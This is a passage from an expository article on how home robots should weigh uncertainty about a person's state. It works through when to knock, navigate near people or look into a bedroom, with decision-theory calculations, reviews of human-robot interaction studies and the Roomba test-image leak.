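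All this assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose that on 18 of the 20 missed visits a blanket hides the person from the camera. A second photograph from the same spot shows the same blanket and produces the same mistake. Even if it corrects the other two misses and raises no false alarms, the risk is still 18 in 738, or 2.4%. A robot that treated the photographs as independent would estimate the expected harm of entering at 0.15 when it was 1.22. To learn something new, the robot needs evidence whose errors would have a different cause, such as a sound, a view from the other side of the doorway, or a picture taken after the person has moved.

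### Planning several steps ahead

The standard mathematical model for choosing among such steps is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduced it to many AI researchers. A designer has to specify:

- the possible states and actions
- how likely each action is to lead from one state to another
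- how good or bad each action is in each state
- how likely each observation is in each state.

"Partially observable" refers to the hidden state, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The robot plans from its belief. In terms of harm, the rule is:

least harm with t steps left = the minimum, over all actions, of [expected harm of the action now + Σ P(observation) × least harm from the new belief with t − 1 steps left]

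*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) presents the usual version, which maximizes reward and can give later rewards less weight. In either version, the robot works backwards. It finds the best last action for every belief it might have at that point, uses those results to choose the action before it, and so on.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates where the tiger is 85% of the time. After the agent hears the tiger once on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected score of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so it is better to listen again. The agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than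 on the other, which makes it 97% sure. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five.

The laundry robot can follow a similar rule. Each independent "free" reading divides the odds that the person should not be disturbed by nine, and each "do not disturb" reading multiplies them by nine. From a base rate of 20%, the robot should enter once "free" readings outnumber "do not disturb" readings by two. Using this difference avoids a fault of the workshop robot described earlier, which approached after any unbroken run of "interruptible" readings, no matter how many earlier readings had indicated the opposite.

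Unlike the tiger, people also change while the robot waits. Suppose that in half an hour 30% of people who should not be disturbed become free, and 7.5% of free people stop being free. After a "do not disturb" reading, p falls from 69% to 51% in that time. A new "free" reading then lowers it to 10%, and the robot can knock. If that reading had come immediately, p would have been 20% and the robot should have kept waiting. Waiting can also raise p. If a "free" reading puts p at 2.7%, it rises to 9% after half an hour.

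Finding the best plan can take a lot of computation. With four actions and two possible readings after each, there are 64 plans of two steps, 16,384 of three and more than a billion of four. Most of these are never the best choice and software can discard them, but Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable only for problems with up to a few dozen states. Larger problems need approximations, such as planning only from the current belief or simulating a sample of possible futures. Exact methods can handle the two-state laundry example, but not a house with several people, each in one of sixteen combinations of conditions.

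### Questions that disturb

In the tiger problem, listening doesn't affect the tiger, but asking about a person's state can cause the harm the robot is trying to avoid. Asking "Are you asleep?" wakes a sleeping person, who can then truthfully answer "no". A POMDP can represent this because it lets the same action both gather information and change the world. A knock tells the robot something about the person and may also wake them. A designer who models the knock as a sensor reading with a small fixed penalty leaves out the second effect.

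The harm of 5 in the laundry example is an average of very different harms. Suppose the harm is 1 for an undressed person, who gets time to cover up, and 9 for a sleeper, and the two are equally common. In the late evening, when p after a "free" reading is 10%, a robot using the average would knock, because the expected loss is 0.77 for knocking and 0.90 for waiting. But if nearly everyone who should not be disturbed at that hour is asleep, the expected loss for knocking is 1.17 and the robot should wait.

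The assumption that a knock always reveals the state is also generous. Suppose 5% of free people fail to answer because they are wearing headphones, and half of those who should not be disturbed fail to answer as well. After a "free" reading, silence would then come from 36 free people and 10 others, and p would rise from 2.7% to 22%. The robot should go away. Knocking again more loudly would be a mistake, because those who didn't answer the first knock include an unusually large share of sleepers. (It is different if the robot has reason to think that someone is hurt.)

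### Quieter ways to find out

A robot can listen at the door without disturbing anyone. Speech is a strong sign that someone is busy, and it was the most useful single clue in the office recordings described earlier. Silence is much less informative because it is equally consistent with sleep, reading and an empty room. The microphone may also pick up a private conversation.

A sign on the door lets the person answer before the robot asks, but people forget to change signs. Leaving a "do not disturb" sign up too long only delays a chore such as delivering laundry, but if someone goes to bed without putting the sign up, the robot may walk in on them. A household might therefore do better with a sign that means "come in", because forgetting to put it up only causes a delay.

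A silent message to the person's phone lets them choose whether to answer. Suppose the message does 0.05 of harm whoever receives it, 60% of free people reply "come in" within two minutes, and 10% of the others reply "not now". Of the 740 visits with a "free" reading, the robot can then enter on 432 without knocking. On the 306 visits with no reply, the risk that the person is not free is 5.9%, and the robot should knock. This plan has an expected harm of 0.29, against 0.43 for knocking at once. The advantage disappears if the phone is not on silent, since a ringtone beside the bed is worse than a knock.

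The message helps because it reduces the number of knocks, even though it often settles nothing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the related point that a question can be worth asking because its answer makes later questions useful. For example, the robot could find out who is in the bedroom by asking someone downstairs. It would then know whose phone to message, though not whether that person is asleep.

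A schedule mostly improves the base rate. It can't show whether a night worker has got up early.

A robot can ask permission in advance, at a time when the question does little harm. At breakfast, it can ask, "May I bring the laundry in at three?" But the resident can't know then whether she will have a headache at three, and the robot may not have asked visitors at all. Robot vacuum cleaners meet people who don't own them and may record video as they map the house. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) asks whether these robots can presume consent.

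An agreement can also make the question unnecessary, by making the fallback less harmful and so leaving less reason to disturb anyone. If the resident doesn't mind finding her basket in the corridor, leaving it there when she is free might do a harm of 0.2 instead of 1. After a "free" reading, leaving the basket then has an expected harm of 0.19, less than half that of knocking.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of social behavior in home robots, uses some of these conventions. One rule requires a robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. In another case, someone sends the robot to offer tea to a person who is on a call in the study. The right response is to wait at the door until the call ends and then ask. Waiting works here because the robot can hear the call end, whereas a nap often ends silently.

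### Deciding when a question is worth it

Recent work on AI assistants applies the same reasoning to unclear instructions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the effort it requires from the user. Across four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules without needing any tuning. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that an assistant may do best to act at once if the user can easily correct the action afterwards. That suits a robot choosing between two shelves for the towels, but not one deciding whether to enter a room where someone may be undressed, because the intrusion can't be undone.

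Some methods value a question by how much uncertainty it removes. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot calculates the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and asks only if this exceeds a penalty for interrupting. That may be reasonable for working out which of several dishes a person is cooking, but it could make a robot knock on a bedroom door at the wrong times. The robot's uncertainty is 0.18 bits after a "free" reading and 0.89 bits after a "do not disturb" reading, so a knock removes about five times as much uncertainty in the second case. If the penalty were fixed between those two values, the robot would knock only when it should stay away. The calculation doesn't include what the robot would do with the answer or whom the question would wake.

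He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested when a household robot should ask over several days of simulated life with ten simulated people. They distinguish under-asking, where the robot acts despite unresolved doubts, from over-asking, where it gets things right mainly by asking all the time. Their score divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step:

clarification utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + ask rate)

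A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question on every second step scores 0.6, the same as one that is right 60% of the time and never asks. The version that asked most often was very accurate, but versions trained to decide when to ask also did well with fewer questions. He and colleagues acknowledge that their score penalizes every question equally. In the laundry example, the penalty for a knock varies almost seventeenfold with the state of the person who hears it.

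### What a question implies and how to gain time

People also learn about a robot from the questions it asks. "Shall I take the black phone or the white one?" suggests that the robot is willing to take a sleeping guest's phone. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, say this problem arises because robot software typically asks about an ambiguous request as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before checking whether any version of the request is acceptable.

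The program first simulates every interpretation of a request. If several are permissible and feasible, the robot asks only about those. If only one is, the robot says it is assuming that meaning and goes ahead. If none is, it explains why it can't comply.

To test this, they showed 80 people one of two videos in which a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal "the cash box". In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal were less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible. They also rated the theft as less permissible themselves, a result about 19 times as likely if the robot's reply made a difference as if it made none. The experiment compares only two replies to one request, and the participants only watched the exchange. Still, it gives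 a reason to check whether a request is permissible before asking about its details. For a bedroom, it seems safer to change the middle rule so that the robot asks for confirmation even when only one interpretation is permissible, as Jackson and Williams suggest for cases where a wrong assumption could have serious consequences.

Sometimes a robot needs only a few more seconds to tell what a person is doing. Bohus and Horvitz (2014), in *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, studied a robot that gave directions beside the elevators in a Microsoft building. It often kept talking to people who were walking away, or said goodbye to people who had only turned their heads. They gave it a model that forecast the probability that someone was about to leave. The robot carried on when the probability was low and said goodbye when it was high. When the probability was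 in between, it said "So…" or paused, which was appropriate whether the person stayed or left and gave the sensors time to gather more evidence.

Over 509 conversations, the share that ended badly because the robot spoke or hesitated too late was:

| | Without hesitation | With hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule for detecting departure | 47.4% | 40.7% |
| Forecasting model | 41.6% | 22.7% |

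Neither change had much effect alone. With both, premature goodbyes rose from 12% to 17%, though the part of this increase due to the detection models was not statistically significant. When the robot hesitated with a drawn-out "So…", some people who were leaving stopped or turned back. Outside a bedroom, the robot should therefore hesitate silently.

People who are awake can also benefit from a warning. When a small desktop robot had to interrupt conversations, users preferred it to judge how interruptible each speaker was from speech, gaze and head position, rather than ignore what the speakers were doing. They also liked it to signal without words that it was about to speak. A robot in the doorway of a study could give a similar signal, letting the person look up when ready or carry on working.

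### The burden of being asked

Even a harmless question can lower people's opinion of a robot. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) had 30 students memorize ten words and walk to a workstation while a robot fetched them a pen. In 450 trials, the robot asked on the way where they were going. The students remembered about as many words as in a trial without a question, but they rated the robot as significantly less helpful. "What station are you going to?" was significantly more distracting than no question, but yes-or-no questions were not. A robot at a door should therefore probably ask "May I come in?" rather than "What are you doing?"

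Asking the question in the middle of the walk rather than at the start made no clear difference. However, *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task caused more errors and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. Mannem and colleagues' questions took only about five seconds, and walking to a workstation may have no natural breaks.

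In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) recorded how 140 people in a virtual office responded to 1,260 requests from a lost robot. Frequent requests didn't significantly reduce help from people with free time, but they did reduce it as people got busier. People also differed greatly in how willing they were to help. A robot that took account of busyness, frequency of requests and individual willingness asked less often than simpler versions and still got more help.

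Saving all questions for people's free time has a drawback, because people want to keep that time for themselves. In a workshop experiment with 28 people, much like the one described earlier, Banerjee and Chernova (2018), in *Efficient Human-Robot Interaction for Robust Autonomy in Task Execution*, found that participants reported a higher workload when the robot chose free moments to ask for help than when it asked at random times, probably because it took up their breaks. Whether people agree to help is therefore a poor measure of how much helping burdens them.

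People seem to mind being asked for help less when the robot has tried something else first. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about an armless office robot that needs someone to press elevator buttons. Eighty percent said they would be more likely to leave their office to help if the robot had already looked for someone at the elevator. Only 47% said they would help again within eight hours if they got to the elevator and found someone else who could have helped, compared with 69% if nobody else was there.

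A robot can also avoid asking the same thing twice by remembering the answer. The household system in *EgoAsk* (2026) stores what people tell it with the person, object and conditions it applies to. Without those limits, a robot could treat "you can come in, I'm only reading" as permission to enter at any time.

If the laundry robot knocks repeatedly, the harm to a free person rises above 0.3. After a "free" reading, knocking is better than waiting only while that harm is below 0.86. For a resident who doesn't mind answering the door once a day, the harm may well reach 0.86 by the fourth knock, and the robot should then save its remaining errands for the next visit.

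## Moving near someone whose state is unclear and backing out after a mistake

To reach the bedroom, the laundry robot may have to cross a living room where somebody is sitting in an armchair. It has no door to knock on, and it affects that person just by going past. Roboticists call this problem social navigation. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behavior to maintain or even improve the experience of the people around it. They list eight principles. Seven are aims: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that people can tell where the robot is going), politeness, keeping to social norms, understanding others, and taking the initiative to resolve a standoff. The eighth, context, determines how much each of the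 others counts. For example, a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one delivering mail.

### Personal distance and cost maps

The simplest way for a robot to represent a person is as a circle it should stay out of. Francis and colleagues use an "intimate" distance of 0.45 metres and a "personal" distance of 1.2 metres. These shrink when space is short, as in an elevator. The space between people in conversation matters too, so a robot has to work out whether two people are talking before it passes between them.

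Planners usually store this information in a cost map. The software divides the floor into small squares, gives each a number for how undesirable it is, and looks for the route with the lowest total. Walls make a square impassable, but personal space only raises its number, so the robot will cross it if the detour is long enough.

The penalty the planner should give each square near a person depends on the person's state, which the robot doesn't know. A walking person needs clear space ahead, and a waiting person may set off in any direction. A person asleep in a chair will stay put but won't pull in their feet to let the robot pass. The planner can weight a square's penalty in each state by the probability of that state, as in the expected-harm calculation.

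Suppose two people are sitting in facing armchairs. Passing between them carries a penalty of 10 if they are talking and 1 if they are both reading, and going round behind the sofa carries a penalty of 3. If q is the probability that they are talking, the robot should pass between them only if the expected penalty, 10q + (1 − q), is less than 3, which means q is below about 22%. A map with one penalty per place doesn't account for how noisily the robot passes, which affects the harm to a sleeper at least as much as where it passes.

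Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, changed the map according to one such state. Their robot, a motorized wheelchair, judged from a pedestrian's posture whether they were looking at a phone. It put a margin of 0.3 metres around the predicted path of an attentive person and 0.5 metres around that of a distracted one, who can't be relied on to step aside. On 61 test images the classifier made three errors. (The paper is inconsistent about which class was larger, so it missed either 1 of 24 distracted people or 2 of 37.)

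Twelve graduate students then walked towards the robot in a corridor, 252 times in all. They rated its smoothness at 4.89 out of 7, compared with 4.14 for a version that predicted their paths but ignored their attention, and 3.96 for one that did neither. Travel times were the same. Tadano and colleagues credit the wider margin around distracted people, but that doesn't fit well with their settings. The version that only predicted paths gave everybody 0.5 metres, and the attention-aware robot never gave more than that, so it isn't clear why the students rated it smoother.

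The researchers suggest replacing the two fixed margins with one that grows with the probability of distraction. If the margin grew in proportion, a person with a 10% chance of being distracted would get 0.32 metres, which is too little if they are in fact distracted. Since 20 centimetres of extra room usually has almost no downside, it seems better to give the full margin even when the probability is quite low.

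Vision-language models can supply penalties that a posture classifier can't. *path-etiquette*, one recent method, has such a model choose among candidate paths. *G2-Nav* (2026) instead uses one to help build the cost map, and leaves the choice of path to simple, conventional software. This makes the model's judgement easier to inspect, because an engineer can look at the map and see which squares it penalised. *G2-Nav* tuned the weights that combine the map's parts on a single long recording of a robot steered by people, and used the same values on a crowded campus. The weights therefore reflect the trade-offs those drivers made, in a recording that did not include passing anyone's bed.

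### The freezing robot problem

A robot that predicts people's movements cautiously can end up unable to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described this as the freezing robot problem. It arises as follows:

1. The robot predicts where each person will be over the next few seconds.
2. The further ahead it looks, the less it knows, so the area where each person might be keeps growing. Someone who could walk at 1 metre per second in any direction fills a 2-metre corridor after one second, and after five could be anywhere in a circle 10 metres wide.
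3. The planner rules out every path that crosses one of these areas.
4. With enough people, or a long enough look ahead, the areas cover the whole floor.
5. The planner concludes that no path is safe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

Moving out of the way can be worse than stopping. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a robot in a university cafeteria that ran into a wall while trying to make way for people.

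Trautman showed that the problem can remain even when the robot knows every person's future path exactly, so it isn't enough to improve the predictions or limit how much their uncertainty grows, as many researchers have tried to do. The robot still has to fit its own path into the space those paths leave, and each extra person can only reduce that space. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder block a corridor however well the robot predicts their paths, but a human walking the other way gets through because the three see her coming and move apart.

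The proposed cure is to predict the people and the robot together. Trautman starts with a separate prediction for each, then multiplies their probabilities by a factor that penalizes closeness. For two paths that come within a distance d of each other at some moment, the factor is:

1 − α × exp(−d² ÷ 2h²)

Here h sets how far the effect reaches and α sets how strong it is. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at three times h. Combinations in which people collide with each other or the robot become very improbable, and in the most likely ones everybody's path bends a little. The robot then follows its own part of the most likely combination. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will always give way because it would produce an obnoxious and possibly dangerous robot.

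He tested the idea over 488 runs in the cafeteria. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative version did about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A planner that didn't account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

### People who don't make room

People cooperate with robots less than this suggests. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, two at a time, build towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove back and forth among them. They scored how much each party did to avoid a collision, with zero for doing nothing and negative scores for moving further into the other's way. The robot averaged 0.03 and the people −0.04 in Michigan, compared with 0.18 and 0.02 in Toulouse. The Toulouse robot weighed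 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot 25. People may have felt free to ignore the smaller one, but the researchers can't separate size from the other differences between the sites.

The robot and people together got more done when the robot ignored people completely than with either of the two versions that used cooperative prediction. But people were less comfortable with the robot that ignored them than with one of those two versions.

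A sleeping person can't cooperate with a robot, and a person looking at a phone may not. Tadano and colleagues cite observational studies in which 12% to 45% of pedestrians were distracted. Trautman's answer is that as the robot gets closer to someone who isn't yielding, it gathers enough evidence to stop predicting that they will, and goes around them. That works for a man in a cafeteria queue, but the robot would have to drive towards someone dozing in an armchair to gather this evidence, and may wake them before it changes course.

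A person the robot knows to be asleep is the easiest to plan around, because they will still be in the same place in five seconds. Planning is harder when the person might be asleep or might be about to stand up, because the robot has to allow for sudden movement and can't count on them to help avoid a collision.

Some methods don't need pedestrians to cooperate. *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians likely to box the robot in and steers away from that area early, though only in moderately dense crowds. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes earlier work in which a simulated robot asked permission to pass between two people who were talking, but asking has the same drawback as knocking. Freezing is still a problem. In indoor trials of *CoopUQ* (2026), robots succeeded every time with one pedestrian, 94% of the time with two and 88% with three. They ran out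 of time mainly because they slowed down or went back and forth among the furniture to stay safe.

### Probability limits and the worst outcomes

Motion planners often put their caution into a limit of this form:

P(collision or intrusion) ≤ β

With β at 1%, the planner discards every movement that has more than a 1% chance of going wrong and picks the best of the rest. The limit is the same no matter how bad the outcome would be.

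An alternative, borrowed from finance, is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average harm in the worst β share of outcomes. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, place it between two older approaches: planning for the worst case, which may rule out every path, and planning for the average, which can neglect rare disasters. For a harm X, the formula is:

CVaR = the minimum, over all values of z, of [z + average of max(0, X − z) ÷ β]

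The laundry robot's late-morning visit shows the difference. After a "free" reading, the chance of disturbing someone is 0.6%. With the usual harms of 50 for an intrusion and 1 for a needless wait, and with β at 5%, the figures are:

| | Enter | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intrusion | 0.6% | 0% |
| Average harm | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of visits | 5.8 | 1 |

A 1% limit on intrusions allows the robot to enter, and entering also does less harm on average. If the aim is to limit harm in the worst 5% of visits, the robot should wait. If the harm from an intrusion were 500, the first row would stay the same and the 5.8 would become 58.

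CVaR is therefore more cautious, but somebody has to choose β, and that choice can determine whether the robot goes in. If β were 100%, CVaR would equal the average harm and the robot would go in. CVaR also loses its advantage when the planner records only whether an intrusion happened. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) points out that capping the CVaR of a yes-or-no event amounts to a stricter limit on its probability. If an intrusion scores 1 and everything else scores 0, capping the average score of the worst 5% of visits at 0.5 limits the probability of an intrusion to 2.5%.

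If either limit is too strict, no movement satisfies it and the robot freezes again. In *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) have the robot start with β close to zero and raise it only until some movement becomes possible, up to a fixed maximum. This is sensible in a crowd, where a robot that stands still may get hit anyway. But a robot outside a bedroom can nearly always stay in the corridor, so it should not accept more risk just because it can't enter safely.

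### Slowing down, stopping short and signalling with movement

The robot can also stop in the doorway, take a second reading from there and continue only if that reading is also "free". Being seen from the doorway does a harm of 10 to someone who should not be disturbed, compared with 50 if the robot comes right in. Of the 740 afternoon visits with a "free" first reading, 20 are to someone who should not be disturbed. An independent second reading catches 18 of these, for a harm of 180, and the other two add 100. The robot also turns back needlessly on 72 visits, which adds 72, so the total harm is 352, or 0.48 per visit.

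That is far better than going straight in (1.35) and nearly as good as knocking (0.43). It is better than knocking if the harm at the doorway is below 8, which may be true for someone asleep if the robot is quiet. It is probably not true for someone undressed, because most of the harm happens as soon as the robot can see them.

A robot can also adjust its distance, volume and speed. Passing farther from an armchair leaves the person in it room to stand up. Saying "excuse me" quietly lets someone who is awake hear it, with less risk of waking someone who is asleep. Slowing down gives the sensors more time and makes the robot less startling, but it also keeps the robot in the room longer. Crossing a 4-metre bedroom takes about 13 seconds at 0.3 metres per second, compared with 4 seconds at 1 metre per second.

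A robot can also endanger people by stopping. Engineers who prove robots safe distinguish between requiring a robot to be at rest when a collision happens and requiring it not to stop where others can't avoid it. A robot parked in a dark doorway meets the first standard, but someone on the way to the bathroom may still fall over it. In Stratton and colleagues' experiment, the smaller robot sometimes got stuck beside a table and kept blocking the person who needed it.

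Movement also tells people what the robot wants. In one experiment, researchers first asked three people to interrupt an office meeting without speaking, using only their speed, distance, gaze, head movements and turning. For trivial matters the actors peered in from outside. In an emergency, one ran in and stood between the two people talking. The researchers then programmed similar behavior into a wheeled robot with a T-shirt for a body and a plain cardboard box for a head. Twenty participants, each in conversation with an interviewer, placed every approach on a scale from least to most interrupting, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. With the robot's head turned towards the participant and its body not rotating, the averages were:

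| Where the robot stopped | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Well outside the door | 19 | 35 |
| At the doorway | 24 | 33 |
| Next to the participant | 44 | 64 |

Speed made a statistically significant difference only when the robot came close. Gaze and rotation had no significant effect, though comments suggested that gaze helped people tell whom the robot was addressing. Almost everyone took the most frantic approach as a sign of an emergency, and several guessed there was a fire. When the robot hung back, many saw it as polite, as if it had noticed the conversation and decided to return later.

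This supports having the laundry robot stop at the doorway, which people found no more interrupting than stopping further away. It is also a reason for the robot never to hurry towards someone just to deal with laundry. But the participants were all awake, and many heard the motors before they saw the robot. A robot's approach may affect a sleeping person only through the noise it makes.

### Leaving, apologizing and remembering

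A robot will eventually enter a room and find that it shouldn't have. It doesn't need to be sure of this before it leaves. If a reading from inside the room contradicts the earlier "free" reading, the chance that the person should not be disturbed returns to 20%. The robot should then leave, because leaving at worst delays the delivery, while staying adds to the intrusion. It should back out the way it came, without turning its camera around the room or stopping to finish the job.

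However, leaving the job half done can create work. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, count the effort of undoing a robot's wrong action as part of the burden it creates, along with the disturbance of having the robot in the way. When they tested earlier methods for household robots with simulated people who adapted to the robot, some methods added more work than they saved. A basket left between the bed and the door would add a little work, so the robot should take it along.

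Whether the robot should apologize depends on the person's state, which is still uncertain. If she is asleep, an apology could wake her. If she has cried out, the robot only needs to say "Sorry, I'm leaving" on its way out.

An apology's effect on trust seems to depend on timing. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot guide made a mistake and later asked people to follow it again. Apologies and promises to do better restored trust when the robot made them with the second request, but not when it made them straight after the mistake. In another experiment, a robot co-worker kept making mistakes. Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to restore its standing fully, and denials were the least effective. Both robots had done a job badly rather than intruded on anyone, so the results may not apply in a bedroom. Still, they suggest the laundry robot should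 address its mistake again before the next delivery, perhaps by saying "I'll knock from now on".

The robot should say it will knock only if its software will make it do so. If an apology restores the resident's trust while the detector still misses one case in ten, she will rely on the robot more than she should.

She will probably also want to know what the robot saw. Afterwards, the robot can tell her in a short message whether the camera recorded anything, whether anyone else has seen the recording and how to delete it. If a remote operator was watching through the camera, saying only that nothing was saved would be true but misleading.

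Finally, the robot has to learn from the mistake, and how much it should change its behavior depends on what the resident says. If she says only "not now", the robot should count one more case. If its 20% base rate came from 10 cases in 50 visits, it would now have 11 in 51, and the risk after a "free" reading would rise from 2.7% to just 3.0%. If she says "never come in before nine", the robot should treat that as a rule and follow it from the next morning, without waiting for more data.

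A robot that learns only from people's corrections will overestimate how well it behaves. People it startles will correct it, but people who sleep through a visit won't, and the robot may count those visits as successes.

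## Undressed people and the harm done by looking

The calculations so far leave out any harm done by the robot's first reading. That reading usually does harm when the person is undressed, because an ordinary camera can only detect this by taking a picture of them. If the laundry robot looks through the half-open door, gets the reading "undressed" and stays in the corridor, it is right to stay out, but it has already taken the picture.

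A more accurate detector doesn't prevent the harm done by looking. If a resident is undressed on 20 of 1,000 visits, a robot with a perfect detector still looks at her 20 times while she is undressed. If the detector misses half of those cases, the robot looks just as often and may also walk in on her ten times. A designer therefore has to count the harm of looking separately from the harm of entering.

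A robot can harm an undressed person just by looking, or seeming to look, at her. Its software may analyse a picture of her, even if it deletes the picture within a second. It may record her. A remote operator may watch her live, or she may be seen by a data labeller, someone who marks what is in pictures so that models can learn from them. The robot may also come towards her, which can frighten her even if it has no camera, because she can't tell that it can't see her. Each harm has a different remedy. A coarser sensor captures less detail, immediate deletion prevents a recording, processing pictures on the robot keeps them from operators and labellers, and staying outside prevents the approach.

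It is debatable whether software does any harm by seeing someone if it keeps no record. In a German survey about cameras in the home, one person wrote that "the decision of who sees me naked is mine alone", which might include machines. Another didn't mind nudity as long as the other "real people" present were of the same gender, which suggests that only being seen by humans mattered to them. One practical reason to count the machine as an observer is that the resident usually can't check what happens to the picture.

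### What people say and how they behave

The survey comes from Maidhof, Hashemifard and colleagues (2022), in *Underneath Your Clothes*, who questioned 134 people online in late 2021 about cameras that watch over people in need of care. The participants rated how comfortable they would be if a camera filmed them during various activities, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 6 (very comfortable). They did this once for their present life and once imagining that they needed care:

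| Activity | Present life | Needing care |
|---|---|---|
| Using the toilet | 1.16 | 1.88 |
| Showering | 1.21 | 2.17 |
| Changing clothes | 1.43 | 2.24 |
| Washing | 1.60 | 2.61 |
| Sleeping | 1.83 | 3.31 |

Participants rated every activity as more acceptable when they imagined needing care, but none of these averages reaches the midpoint of 3.5. Acceptance rose most for sleeping and least for using the toilet. In a follow-up question, 82% of those who answered said that nudity had influenced their ratings. The participants were 31 years old on average, nearly all were healthy and none needed care, so the right-hand column shows what young people imagine they would accept. Earlier German research that Maidhof and colleagues review found that people would accept monitoring much more readily in a living room than in a bedroom or bathroom, and that older and ill participants accepted it more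 than healthy ones.

Participants also disagreed about what a camera image should hide, so no single default will suit everyone. The most common answer was the intimate areas, followed by everything from neck to knee. Some wanted the face hidden, some the whole body and some nothing.

What people do around a camera may differ from what they say. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) describes an experiment with 18 people aged 69 to 88. Each imagined that a caregiver was watching them through a device while they prepared a surprise party for that caregiver. Six had a camera on the wall, six a robot that stood still and six a robot that followed them around. Both robots carried a visible webcam. The researchers counted attempts to hide, such as covering the lens, turning away or holding flowers behind one's back.

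Four of the six people with the wall camera hid something, compared with one of the six with each robot. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a robot that follows someone around constantly reminds them that it may be watching. They call the difference significant, but the p-value of 0.057 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. That p-value also counts only differences in the direction they found. Counting both directions gives about 0.11, so the result could easily be chance.

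If this result holds up, people would protect themselves least from the cameras that can follow them into the bedroom, which would be a problem for home robots. The participants roughly understood what the robots could do, but some said they hadn't thought of hiding, and others assumed the caregiver wasn't watching just then.

When the participants imagined having the device at home, their comfort with showering fell by 1.3 points on average. Their comfort with having sex with a partner fell by about 5 points for the wall camera and the stationary robot, but by only half a point for the mobile robot. Caine and colleagues suggest that people thought they could send it out of the room. If so, their comfort depends on the robot leaving when told.

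*Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 19 Americans about a home robot with features taken from products on sale. The participants expected physical privacy controls and clear signs that the robot was collecting data. They also worried about what it could infer from that data. A shutter over the lens would meet both expectations, because an undressed person can check it at a glance, whereas a setting in an app requires her to trust the software.

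*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends making privacy the default. The system would blur or simplify its view whenever it doesn't need detail, store summaries instead of raw data, and show what it is sensing and who has access. The paper notes that clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strict limits. A resident who depends on those clinicians may find it hard to insist on the limits.

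### The pictures from test robot vacuums

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child, as PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) recounts. The pictures came from the homes of people testing the robots. They went to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a company that arranges the labelling of training data, according to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label objects in the rooms, then shared at least 15 images in social media groups. MIT Technology Review obtained the images and reported on them in December 2022. iRobot confirmed that they were genuine, as Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* notes, but said that they came from test devices, not customers' vacuums.

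The testers had signed agreements. *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) describes a general agreement, provided by several of them, that allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning without stating that other people would look at them. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests involving labelling had their own terms. The company also said it encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, "including children", from any space where the robot operated. This advice leaves testers to keep themselves and their families away from a machine that moves around the house by itself. The arrangement also lets one person agree on behalf of everyone who lives there.

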